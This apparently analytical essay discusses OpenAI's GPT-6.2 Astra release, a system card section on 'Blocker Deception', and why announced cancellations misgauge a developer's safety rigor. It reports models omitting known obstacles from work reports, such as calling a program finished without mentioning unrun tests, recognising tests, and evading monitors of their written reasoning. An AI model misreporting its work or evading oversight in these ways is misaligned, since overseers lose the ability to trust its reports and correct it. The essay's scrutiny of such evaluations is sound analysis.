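On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent that couldn't run a program's tests might describe the program as finished and not mention the tests.

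This resembles one of the problems that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's lapses may have been milder or less frequent than the shelved model's, or OpenAI may have decided that better monitoring made them acceptable. It may also have lowered its standard, with a competitor about to list its shares and a funding round in progress. Published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI disclosed the problem in its summary, which suggests that it was not trying to hide it.

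The other alignment results are also hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that similar scores should worry readers. He may be right, but a model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would be more informative than another score.

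### Which decisions become public

People learned about the GPT-4o update because its fault was obvious to a very large number of users within days. If a model had given slightly worse advice to a few people, it might have stayed in use for months before anyone traced the problem to a particular release. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped a planned launch. A company that rejects an early version before setting a launch date usually has no cancellation to report.

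Announced cancellations are therefore a poor guide to how strict a company is. Suppose one developer catches eight of ten faulty models early and discards them without comment. Another catches two of ten, both just before launch, and announces the delays. The second developer will look more careful, although it released eight faulty models and the first released two.

Two decisions at one company also cannot give a failure rate for either way of organising safety work. They came 17 months apart and involved different kinds of product, and far more was at stake in 2026. Estimating a rate would require a list of every version OpenAI considered releasing, including the ones it dropped, with the test scores, the testers' comments and the reasons for each decision. Someone would also have to keep checking the released models for faults the tests had missed.
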